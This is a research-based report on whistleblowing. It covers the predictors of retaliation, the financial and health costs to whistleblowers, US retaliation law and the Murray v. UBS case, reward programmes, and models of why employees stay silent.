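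The second strongest predictor was how many people knew who had made the report. On a scale from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well), reporters rated their treatment by management at 3.15 when nobody knew their identity and 1.97 when it was widely known. Secrecy presumably protects reporters because managers need to know who they are to punish them. But part of the difference may arise because colleagues who see someone in a dispute with management learn who complained.

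Reports that combine a public-interest concern with a personal grievance also tend to go badly for the people who make them. A nurse might report unsafe staffing and, in the same letter, complain that her manager has denied her leave. In the cases that managers and governance staff described, 54% of people who made such mixed reports were treated badly, compared with 34% of reporters overall. Brown and colleagues think that managers often mistake these reports for mere grievances and handle them the wrong way. Mixed reports are also more likely to accuse managers (82%, compared with 51% of purely public-interest reports), so some of the extra risk comes from the accused person's rank. Similarly, in the Greenwich study, half of the callers who had first reported through a formal grievance procedure, and who described a response, had been formally punished.

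In the cases that managers and governance staff described, whistleblowers' earlier conflicts with management, disciplinary proceedings and employment complaints did not significantly predict whether management treated them badly after they reported. Employers sometimes say that they acted against a whistleblower because of an older dispute. If that were the usual explanation, people with such disputes should have fared worse. The finding therefore gives that explanation little support, although it cannot settle what happened in any one case.

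In a study of staff at an American military base, Rehg and colleagues (2008) found that men were more likely to experience retaliation if they had little power in the organisation, while women's risk rose with the seriousness of the wrongdoing. Both fared worse when they lacked support from others. In the Australian evidence, seriousness predicted bad treatment in the reporters' answers but not in those of managers and governance staff. One possible reason is that people who have suffered for a report come to see the wrongdoing as more serious than they first thought.

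Researchers also disagree about whether rank protects people who report. Near and Miceli expected managers to be less free to punish employees who are hard to replace, and Brown and colleagues did find that ordinary employees felt worse treated than managers or governance staff. The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian organisation that advises whistleblowers, reviewed its clients from 2023 and 2024 in *Women and Whistleblowing* (2025). HR Leader reports that junior clients were more likely to suffer reprisal, and that women were more likely to suffer it the less they earned. The American Board found no sign that gender, salary or age affected what happened to identified reporters in 2010. In the Greenwich study, employers tended to ignore junior staff but to dismiss senior staff sooner.

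These results are easier to reconcile if rank affects the type of retaliation as well as its likelihood. A junior employee who complains may face months of hostility from a supervisor but pose little threat to the people at the top. An executive has fewer places to report inside the organisation and can do more damage by reporting outside it, so the company has a stronger reason to remove her quickly.

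People who reported wrongdoing said management treated them better when more people had reported the same thing, although managers and governance staff did not notice this effect. Smith and Brown note that whistleblowers face a much greater risk of mistreatment when the organisation does not formally substantiate their report. One possible reason is that organisations punish people whose claims they sincerely believe to be false. Another is that an organisation that is hostile to a whistleblower may be less willing to find that she was right.

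### Whether going outside causes retaliation

People who report externally tend to suffer more retaliation, but employers may not be punishing them for going outside, because most of them reported internally first. According to *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, 90% of reporters in the first Australian survey started internally, and only 15% went outside at any point. In the Greenwich study, 91% of first reports were internal, compared with 60% of third reports. An employee whose manager punishes her for an internal report has a new reason to contact a regulator and may also have less to lose.

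Retaliation can therefore come before the external report and help cause it. Rehg and colleagues found that retaliation was associated with later use of external channels among women, though not among men. The National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* reports that, in an earlier survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 72% of employees who experienced retaliation said it happened within three weeks of their first report. Few people would have given up on internal channels by then, so the timing is also consistent with retaliation coming first.

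The same difficulty affects repeated reports. Among callers in the Greenwich study who described a response, the share who had lost their jobs rose from 24% after a first report to 32% after a third. Persistence may anger employers, but people whose managers fix the problem also have no need to report it a third time, so those who persist are more likely to work for employers who handled the first two reports badly.

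To separate these explanations, researchers would need to question the same employees repeatedly, starting before anyone retaliated, but few have done so. Edirisinghe and colleagues criticise the field for relying on cross-sectional studies, which collect information at a single point in time. Such studies can show that external reporting and retaliation go together, but not reliably which came first. Reporting to a regulator also does not always provoke the harshest response. Callers who had first gone to a regulator described more harassment and obstruction than others, but less formal punishment and fewer dismissals.

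Employers can apparently lower the risk by planning for it. In the second Australian study, reporters whose organisation considered the dangers to them as soon as they spoke up rated their treatment by management at 3.8 out of 5. The rating was only 2.8 when the organisation waited until problems appeared, and 2.5 when it never considered the dangers. Only 8% of reporters knew of any such assessment in their case. Organisations that assess risks early are probably better run in other ways, so the practice itself may account for only part of the gap. National culture might also matter. Edirisinghe and colleagues mention a suggestion that Norwegian whistleblowers fare better because managers and employees there are on a more equal footing.

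### Careers and income

Retaliation rates do not measure how much a whistleblower loses. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell tried to estimate this in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* by surveying 92 people, mostly in the United States and Britain. Of these, 63% said their employer had dismissed them, and 28% had resigned. Some had been demoted first.

Sixty of the whistleblowers gave their earnings before and after speaking up. Forty earned less than before, nine earned about the same and eleven earned more. The whistleblowers who became unemployed were out of work for an average of three and a half years. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, 71% believed employers in their industry had blacklisted them, in writing or by word of mouth.

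Whistleblowers had legal and retraining costs as well as lost income. Of the forty people who estimated their legal expenses, ten had spent more than £100,000. Twenty-nine people had tried to retrain for other work, at an average cost of about £16,000 each. Of those who reported how long they had spent on their cases, about 40% had spent more than 1,000 hours, the equivalent of six months in a full-time job.

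Kenny and colleagues put the average total cost at £216,987 a person. A typical respondent lost far less, since 58% reported total costs of £100,000 or less. The average for those who lost earnings was £483,654. If that average covers the 40 people whose earnings fell, they bore almost all of the group's costs.

None of these figures describes whistleblowers in general. Kenny and colleagues surveyed only people who had already left or lost their role because of a disclosure, and found them largely through advocacy groups, so the survey cannot show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs. The researchers suggest that their figures may be too low, since people in touch with advocacy groups have more support than others in the same position. But the figures could also be too high, because people with the worst problems have the most reason to contact such groups.

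Outcomes varied more in the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of the people in their sample, made little or no difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, one of those it helped, received $2.5 million after exposing pollution by an American utility, but she did not work for the utility, so it could not dismiss her.

Employees who keep their jobs can do well too. Dennis Gentilin was a junior currency trader at National Australia Bank when he noticed colleagues misreporting transactions. He told a senior manager, who did nothing. A year later he tried again, and the bank soon uncovered losses of $360 million. Gentilin stayed for another 12 years and rose to lead a sales desk. He told Brown and colleagues that luck had played a part, because everyone associated with the misconduct resigned or lost their jobs, so he never had to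 work with them again. Senior colleagues also kept giving him opportunities.

A count of dismissals would miss some of the losses that follow reporting. One Australian public servant reported what was then the organisation's biggest fraud, and the authorities successfully prosecuted those responsible. Management took the report seriously and did not punish the employee. Even so, the employee told researchers they had since stayed in "low-key positions" to avoid the stress of finding another fraud. The organisation lost the ambition of someone who was good at spotting dishonesty.

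### Health

Estimates of harm to health vary for the same reasons as retaliation rates. In the Greenwich study, 16% of callers said raising a concern had given them a health problem, and four-fifths of those callers were on sick leave. The advisers were trying to help callers rather than survey them, so some callers may not have mentioned their health problems. Of the former employees Kenny and colleagues surveyed, 66% said their mental health had worsened and 67% said their physical health had. All respondents attributed the changes in their health to the disclosure.

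Smaller studies also describe serious harm. According to Beri and Baker, Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies, and 13 reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Edirisinghe and colleagues write that Park and Lewis (2018) documented anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts among whistleblowers in South Korea. But neither study shows how many would have been unwell if they had not blown the whistle.

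The Dutch study *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden and colleagues, 2019) compared whistleblowers with other groups. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression or poor sleep, and 48% had symptoms at a clinical level. These problems were much more common than in the general population. The sample was only 27 people, and the comparison was made after they had reported, so it cannot show how healthy they were before.

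Whistleblowing could damage health in several ways. Discovering that an employer is endangering patients is distressing, and so is a lawsuit that lasts for years. In the second Australian survey, whistleblowers described stress and isolation more often than formal punishment. Many whistleblowers might therefore become unwell even if their employer never retaliates, particularly if it does not tell them what happened to their report.

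Research on all these outcomes is limited, and most of it relies on whistleblowers' own accounts. Edirisinghe and colleagues excluded 656 papers from their review because the journals were not on an approved list for business schools. This kept the quality of the journals high but may have left out useful medical research. Managers, advice-line records and workforce surveys all support the basic finding that some whistleblowers suffer badly. Estimates of how long the harm lasts are much less reliable, because hardly anyone has spent years following a representative group of whistleblowers, one that includes people whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem.

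## Legal protection, rewards and why claims fail

Retaliation would deter fewer people if the law reliably restored what whistleblowers lost. The argument that organisations lose their critics depends on the premise that the law seldom does this. The American law for employees of listed companies is a hard test of that premise because it was meant to be generous. Congress included it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron had often fired employees who tried to report misconduct internally. An employee who wins a claim can get back their job and lost pay, and receive other compensation. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly quotes a law professor who called the statute "the most important whistleblower protection law in the world".

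### How a retaliation claim works

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted his case in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that trading desk leaders were pressing him to skew his reports, and that this was unethical and illegal. The supervisor later told him to write what the business line wanted, and soon afterwards recommended removing him, despite having given him a very strong review a couple of months earlier. UBS fired Murray in February 2012.

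To win, an employee like Murray first has to show that the law covers the subject of the report. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be criminal fraud or a violation of securities law. A mistaken belief can still qualify, but the statute does not protect a sincere report about something else, such as a reckless business strategy.

The whistleblower must also have reported to a recipient whom the law covers. Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, about possible securities violations, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to court. According to Fox Rothschild's *Justices Say Dodd-Frank’s Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the act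 did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC.

A lower court had thought such a literal reading would narrow the protection "to the point of absurdity", as Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* recounts. The Supreme Court answered that judges must apply the definition as Congress wrote it. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* explains, but Somers had not used that law, which would have required him to complain to the Labor Department first.

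The law firm Morrison & Foerster notes that the ruling excludes people who had reported only internally when their employer retaliated, and that most reports are internal. Employers generally want to hear about a problem before a regulator does, but the ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to tell the SEC first, or at least on the same day.

The employee must show that the employer knew about the report. This was simple for Murray, because he had told the man who recommended his removal. It is much harder for someone who used an anonymous hotline, because even if a manager guesses correctly who made the report, the employee has to prove that the manager knew.

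The employee must next link the report to the harm, which can be a dismissal, a demotion, harassment or other worse treatment. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor", though it need not have been the main reason. The Second Circuit appeals court threw out Murray's jury verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not also required him to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in 2024, taking retaliatory intent to mean something like hostility and finding no such requirement in the statute. For example, a supervisor who moves a whistleblower out of a job because he sincerely thinks she would be happier elsewhere has still treated her worse because of her report.

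If the employee proves all this, the employer can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a much higher standard of proof than the employee has to meet. UBS told the jury that it had cut Murray's job because of difficult markets and a $2 billion loss on a London trading desk, but the jury did not accept this.

Business groups objected that without a test of intent, innocent employers would be liable. They gave the example of an employee whose report drives away a client, leaving the employee with no work. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the employer will win if it can show that it would have cut the job had the client left for some other reason. This is a good answer in principle, but an employer may find it hard to prove what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

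### Fourteen years without a final result

After Murray won in the Supreme Court, his case returned to the Second Circuit (2025), where UBS challenged the trial judge's instructions to the jury. The judge had told jurors that a report is a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. UBS argued that jurors could have decided that whistleblowing tends to get people fired, without finding that it got Murray fired. It also argued that they could have counted an effect that did not contribute to the dismissal. UBS (2025) later gave the example of a report that merely delayed it.

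The appeals court threw out the verdict again. A contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", Judge Michael Park wrote, according to Insurance Journal (2025). UBS therefore did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills.

The court's distinction makes sense, since a report that only postponed Murray's dismissal would not have cost him his job. But the jurors probably did not misunderstand the question in this way. When they asked the trial judge to clarify the instruction, she told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's report had affected the decision "in any way" because of it. UBS had said it was comfortable with that wording.

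Murray asked the Supreme Court to rule that employers act unlawfully if they let whistleblowing affect such decisions in any way, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). UBS wanted the Court to refuse the case or else make retaliation harder to prove. The Court refused the case in November 2025. Jarvis (2026) reports in *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case* that a federal judge ordered a full retrial the following February. Fourteen years after UBS fired him, Murray had won before a jury and the Supreme Court but still had no final judgment.

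### Where claims fail

Few claims get as far as a jury. An employee who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley must first complain to OSHA, part of the Labor Department. Either side can then ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges. If the department has not finished within 180 days, the employee may go to federal court instead, as Murray did.

Moberly read every OSHA decision on complaints filed in the law's first three years, along with the judges' decisions up to June 2006. Of 491 employees who complained, 361 received a decision from OSHA, and 13 of them won. The judges decided 93 cases and found for six employees.

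Most of the losing employees never got a ruling on whether their employer had punished them for whistleblowing. Two-thirds of OSHA's rejections, and 95% of the judges', rested on a missed deadline or some other unmet legal requirement. Employees had 90 days from the retaliation to file, and missing that deadline accounted for 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third before the judges. Someone who has just lost a job may well spend those three months looking for work before thinking about a lawyer.

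The judges also consistently refused to protect people who worked for listed companies' privately held subsidiaries or contractors, although the statute mentions contractors. They rejected claims from employees who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders.

OSHA seems to have been too strict when it did consider the cause of the harm. It found for the employee in only 10.7% of those cases, while the judges did so in 55.6% of theirs. The judges' figure comes from only about ten cases, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, Moberly concludes that OSHA often misapplied a burden of proof that Congress had designed to favour employees, and thinks the agency's regulations and tight budget contributed.

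Congress and the courts later removed some of these obstacles. The Dodd-Frank Act doubled the deadline to 180 days and made clear that Sarbanes-Oxley covers subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended protection to employees of private contractors. The win rate still fell, which suggests that these obstacles were not the main reason it was low. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA upheld nine Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 466.

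Workplace safety complaints, which make up about 70% of OSHA's retaliation work, have a shorter filing deadline of 30 calendar days from the retaliation. Employees also depend on the government to take their case to court. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, if OSHA's investigator finds that retaliation probably occurred, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue on the employee's behalf.

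OSHA also has fewer staff to handle complaints. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while the number of complaints it took on rose from 3,243 to 3,352, or from about 22 per employee to 29. The department's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of the 114 to a new civil rights office, which would handle all whistleblower complaints except those about workplace safety. About 30% of complaints fall under the laws that would move, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*, so the plan would divide the staff roughly in line with the work, without shortening the queue.

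Countries differ on how large a part the disclosure must have played in the employer's decision. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair under the Employment Rights Act 1996 only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it. A British employee fired mainly for lateness and partly for whistleblowing would therefore lose that claim, while an American covered by Sarbanes-Oxley might win. For lesser harms in Britain, such as a missed promotion, it is enough that the disclosure materially influenced the employer.

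### What win rates measure

A win rate depends heavily on which claims the denominator includes. The table uses Moberly's counts and OSHA's statistics, the latest of which cover 2023.

| Claims | Employee wins among decided claims | Wins and settlements among all completed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley at OSHA, 2002–2005 | 13 of 361 (3.6%) | 70 of 491 (14%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley before judges, to June 2006 | 6 of 93 (6.5%) | 48 of 230 (21%) |
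| Sarbanes-Oxley at OSHA, 2018–2023 | 9 of 475 (1.9%) | 165 of 803 (21%) |
| All retaliation laws at OSHA, 2023 | 23 of 2,177 (1.1%) | 891 of 3,649 (24%) |

Whistleblowers won 1% of decided cases in 2023, but 24% of complaints ended well for the employee by OSHA's count, which includes settlements as positive outcomes. An earlier review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that whistleblowers received a favourable outcome in a minority of cases, and that OSHA's data somewhat overstated that share.

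Neither percentage measures how many claimants were right. Suppose 100 employees bring claims, of which 40 are strong and 60 weak. Employers can usually recognise a strong claim, so they settle 30 of the 40. The other 70 claims go to court, where eight of the ten strong ones and three of the 60 weak ones succeed. In total, 41 claimants obtain something, including 38 of the 40 with strong claims. But the win rate in court is 11 out of 70, or 16%, and a newspaper might conclude from that figure that the law had failed.

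The win rate would also be 16% in a very different system, where only 16 of the 100 claims were strong, no employer settled, and the courts got every case right. Someone who knew only the win rate could not tell these two systems apart, or distinguish either from one in which judges rejected dozens of good claims.

The Center for Public Integrity (2010) counted 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims that the Labor Department had upheld and 1,066 that it had rejected. Many early claims failed on a deadline or a technicality before anyone had judged the facts, so weak complaints cannot explain all the losses. They probably explain some, because employees can file without a lawyer and some sincerely mistake an ordinary dismissal for retaliation. Defence lawyers go further, as they did in 2010, and argue that most complaints are weak.

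Settlements are also ambiguous, because an employer may settle a weak claim to avoid bad publicity or the higher cost of a hearing. In Moberly's data, 17% of the cases that employers won at OSHA settled afterwards, a higher rate than before the decision. Withdrawn claims can be strong as well as weak. Almost half of the employees who withdrew at the judges' stage said they were going to federal court, perhaps hoping for more money from a jury.

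Employees lose most other kinds of employment claim too. Moberly found that they won 13% of employment cases in federal court between 1979 and 2000, while people suing over injuries and contracts won 62%. At the agency that handles discrimination complaints, the win rate ranged from about 5% for age claims to 14% for sexual harassment claims. Whistleblowers did worse than most of these groups, but the larger gap is between employees and other plaintiffs. One reason may be that a dismissal usually has several possible explanations, and the employer holds most of the evidence about which one is true.

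Studies of other countries have the same problems. *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Project and the International Bar Association of litigation under national whistleblower laws, found that many countries' laws had produced few or no published decisions, and that employees lost most of the cases that courts did decide. A lack of published decisions is more likely to mean that employees don't know about the law or don't trust it than that employers obey it. In Britain, many whistleblowing claims are settled or withdrawn before a tribunal hears them, so we can infer little about those claims from the win rate at hearings.

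The law probably seldom makes whistleblowers whole in the United States, although the win rates that people usually cite for this are poor evidence. The best evidence of whether employees recover what they lost would be the size of settlements. Moberly requested these figures under freedom of information law but had not obtained them when he published, so a settlement could be worth two years' salary or two weeks'. Still, about three-quarters of complaints to OSHA end without a win or a settlement there, and employees who settle usually accept less than their full claim. Those who fight on may face years of delay and large legal bills.

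### How rewards work

Reward programmes pay for information that leads to a successful case, whether or not the employer retaliated. The United States has the largest programmes.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, for example by billing a public health programme for treatment that no patient received. The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does, the whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of the money recovered. If it declines and the whistleblower wins alone, the share is 25–30%.

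The Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's whistleblower programme, which covers violations of securities law. The whistleblower sends a tip, which can be anonymous if a lawyer submits it, and the SEC brings the case. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10–30% of what the government collects. The SEC also bars companies from using contracts that make it harder for employees to contact it.

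A few people receive most of the money. In fiscal year 2023 the SEC awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. In 2024 it awarded about $255 million to 47 people. It received more than 18,000 tips in 2023. Cases take years, so one year's awards do not correspond to that year's tips, but someone who sends a tip cannot count on being paid.

Whistleblowers can also lose an award by going to a journalist before the SEC. One man tipped off a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. An appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay him, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. The programme pays people for helping the SEC, so a tip to a journalist may serve the public without earning an award.

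### Whether money brings out useful reports

Evidence from healthcare frauds and state reward laws suggests that rewards work, but it does not show whether they also attract many bad claims.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos addressed this objection in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), a study of lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives, they filed more lawsuits. The government investigated these lawsuits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlement. If the money had mainly attracted people with nothing useful to report, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller share. Some companies may have settled just to end the dispute, so the government's decisions to join are stronger evidence than the settlements.

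Smaller sums may also be enough to encourage employees to speak up. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to OSHA when American states raised unemployment benefits. The likely reason is that losing a job became less frightening. Unemployment benefits also have an advantage over rewards and lawsuits because they arrive soon after dismissal and do not depend on the outcome of a case.

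Companies have often objected that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels, so a manager who would have fixed a problem in a week may first hear about it from a federal investigator. The SEC tried to address this in its rules. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported on the earlier date, and using the internal system can increase the award. But under *Digital Realty*, an employee who has told only the company does not yet have Dodd-Frank protection against retaliation. Although the award rules encourage reporting internally first, a cautious lawyer will therefore probably advise going to the SEC at once.

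Another worry is that whistleblowers will wait for a fraud to grow, because a larger recovery means a larger reward. Under the False Claims Act, however, only the first person to file a lawsuit about a fraud can normally claim a share, so anyone who waits may lose the reward to a colleague. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay. These rules work best when several people know about the fraud, because an employee who is sure that nobody else has noticed has less reason to hurry.

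Rewards can also go to people who took part in the wrongdoing. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told American authorities how the bank helped clients evade tax. He went to prison for his own role, and in 2012 the Internal Revenue Service awarded him $104 million under its own, separate programme. Participants often know the most about a well-hidden fraud, so a programme that excluded them all would lose some of its best witnesses, though many people find such rewards offensive. The False Claims Act allows courts to cut the share of someone who planned the fraud, and denies any share to someone convicted for taking part in it. This is a reasonable compromise, although it may discourage a junior employee who followed orders and fears prosecution.

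Rewards are much less useful to employees who report danger rather than financial wrongdoing. The payment is a share of what the government recovers, so a nurse who reports fraudulent bills may become rich, while one who reports that her ward has too few staff at night will usually receive nothing, even if her report saves lives. If a report prevents an accident, there is no loss to recover and perhaps no violation to punish. These employees need protection from retaliation and an income after dismissal far more than a possible award.

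## Why most employees stay silent

The chilling effect of retaliation could do more damage than the retaliation itself, since dismissing one critic may silence dozens of others. The effect is hard to measure because employees who say nothing may be frightened, discouraged or content.

Employees probably keep quiet about everyday concerns more often than about clear wrongdoing. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 34 of the 40 employees interviewed said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. In the 2010 survey of American federal employees, by contrast, most of those who had witnessed wrongdoing told somebody about it.

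### A simple rule for speaking up

An employee with a concern may stay silent because she fears that speaking up will harm her, or because she expects it to change nothing. An employee who agrees with management is also silent, but she has no concern to withhold.

A simple rule separates two reasons for silence, fear and futility. An employee speaks up if p × B is greater than q × C, where p is the chance that speaking up brings about a change, B is the value of that change to her, q is the chance of reprisal, and C is the harm a reprisal would do her.

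Suppose an employee thinks that speaking up has a 20% chance of succeeding, which she values at 100, and a 30% chance of provoking retaliation, which she counts as a loss of 50. Her expected benefit is 20 and her expected loss is 15, so she speaks. If the company then fires a colleague for complaining, this could have a chilling effect by raising her estimate of the chance of retaliation to 50%. Her expected loss would rise to 25, and she would keep quiet.

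Suppose instead that the company fires nobody but ignores a colleague's warning, and the employee lowers her estimate of p to 0.1. The expected benefit falls to 10, which is less than the original cost of 15, so she is silent again. Before the company ignored the warning, she would have spoken at any q below 0.4. Now q has to be below 0.2, so she would need much stronger protection from reprisal. If she thought p was zero, no amount of protection would persuade her.

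A single event often changes employees' estimates of both the risk of speaking up and the chance that it will help. When a company fires a critic and leaves the problem alone, other employees learn that speaking up is dangerous and useless.

The rule leaves out duty, and some people speak because they think they ought to, whatever the likely result. If doing her duty is worth 10 to the employee, she speaks in both cases above, because the total benefit is 30 against a loss of 25 after the firing, and 20 against 15 after the ignored warning. The rule also leaves out loyalty to other people. A fifth of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet partly to avoid harming or embarrassing someone else.

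The rule also assumes that people weigh their chances calmly. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that frightened people remember bad outcomes more readily, which could lead them to overestimate q.

### Whether fear or futility weighs more

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of information about possible problems. In their model, employees collectively judge how dangerous and futile it is to speak. They compare stories and watch what happens to each other until they share a belief about what is safe to mention.

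In the later interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had felt unable to speak indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had already taken a complaint to the boss, who told the colleague not to expect any more than she had. From this, the woman concluded that she would get nowhere and would only make herself look bad.

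The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |

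Slightly more people cited futility than retaliation, ten against nine. If fear includes worries about reputation and relationships, it was probably the more common reason. This leaves unproven Near and Miceli's suspicion that futility deters people more than punishment does. The interviewees were also part-time business students in one city, and only 20% of them mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and someone who stays silent about that might still report a fraud.

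The fear of a bad reputation deserves more attention than it usually gets. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once people call someone a troublemaker, they trust her less and stop cooperating with her, and eventually she cannot do her job well. C in the rule above can therefore be large even if no manager takes formal action. Laws against retaliatory dismissal do little to reduce this harm.

Larger studies suggest that the problem extends beyond business students, but they do not separate fear from futility either. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, Morrison, See and Pan found that feeling powerless contributed to silence. The effect was much weaker when employees thought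 their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* Powerless employees have reason to expect that managers will ignore them and that managers can punish them, so powerlessness could lead to silence through either fear or futility.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Some employees stay silent without weighing the risks because they take for granted that speaking up is risky or inappropriate in certain situations. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined such beliefs in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They began with interviews at a large corporation and found that these beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company.

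*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists five of these beliefs. Employees assume that the boss will take criticism of a project personally, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they should never go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up damages careers. Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped to explain silence beyond what other factors could. They also found that people may not feel afraid, and that speaking can simply seem "wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

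These beliefs can persist even when they are false. Suppose the employee in the earlier example believes q is 0.5 when it is 0.1. She weighs a benefit of 20 against an expected loss of 25, although the true expected loss is only 5. She therefore says nothing and never finds out that her manager would have welcomed the warning. Even a manager who has never punished anyone can have a silent team, perhaps because its members learned their caution in earlier jobs. Silence is thus not always evidence of retaliation, and managers who merely refrain from punishing people may still hear very little.

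### Rewards for agreeing with the boss

Employees may also hide their opinions because they gain by agreeing with their supervisors. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how this can happen even when the firm wants the truth. Suppose a firm wants an employee to research a question carefully, but has no objective way to check her answer. Her supervisor compares it with his own opinion and rewards her if the two are close. This encourages her to do the research, because careful work should bring her answer closer to a competent supervisor's opinion. But if she has some idea of what he thinks, it also encourages her to move her answer towards his.

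For example, an engineer's tests might suggest that a part has a 10% chance of failing. She senses that her supervisor believes the figure is 2%, so she reports 4%. The supervisor takes this as independent support for his view, although she has partly repeated his own opinion. He would have been better informed if she had said nothing, because he would at least have known that he had no independent check on his estimate.

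Stronger rewards produce more effort but less honesty, so Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better not to use incentive pay. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagree. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that a firm with the best possible contract can get both hard work and honest reports, so the conflict is not inevitable. But the typical annual appraisal is unlikely to be such a contract. One research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that his employer rewarded "the ones who go along with the plan".

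### What a lack of complaints can mean

A manager who attracts no complaints may be honest, or he may be very good at intimidation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) explain the second possibility in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, using a model with three participants, such as a head office, a manager and an employee who knows whether the manager is corrupt. The manager cannot see whether the employee has complained, but he can see when head office starts an investigation, and he can threaten to punish her if it does.

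If head office investigates only after complaints, a manager who is investigated knows that his employee complained. A severe enough threat of retaliation then keeps her quiet. Because she is quiet, there is no investigation and he never has to carry out the threat, so he loses almost nothing by making it. Head office sees no complaints and no retaliation, just as it would if the manager were honest.

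Surveys that measure retaliation among people who reported leave out anyone whom threats deterred from reporting. A low retaliation rate is therefore reassuring only if there is some other reason to think people feel free to report.

In the model, the solution is for head office to investigate some managers nobody has complained about. A manager under investigation then cannot be sure that the employee spoke. To maintain his threat, he would sometimes have to punish an employee who had kept quiet, and retaliation harms him too. An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), recommends getting people to complain first and increasing enforcement afterwards. For example, head office could begin by investigating 10% of managers after a complaint and 5% without one, and later raise these rates to 60% and 30%. The ratio is still two to one, so a manager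 under investigation can infer no more about who complained than before. The disadvantage is that honest managers face more investigations, while some justified complaints go uninvestigated.

An experiment at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh suggests that workers have complaints they don't report. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, tested a survey system that automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. This gave workers plausible deniability, because a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Researchers can still work out the true rate. If the system turns 20 of 100 answers into complaints and the final count is 24, four of the other 80 workers complained, or 5%.

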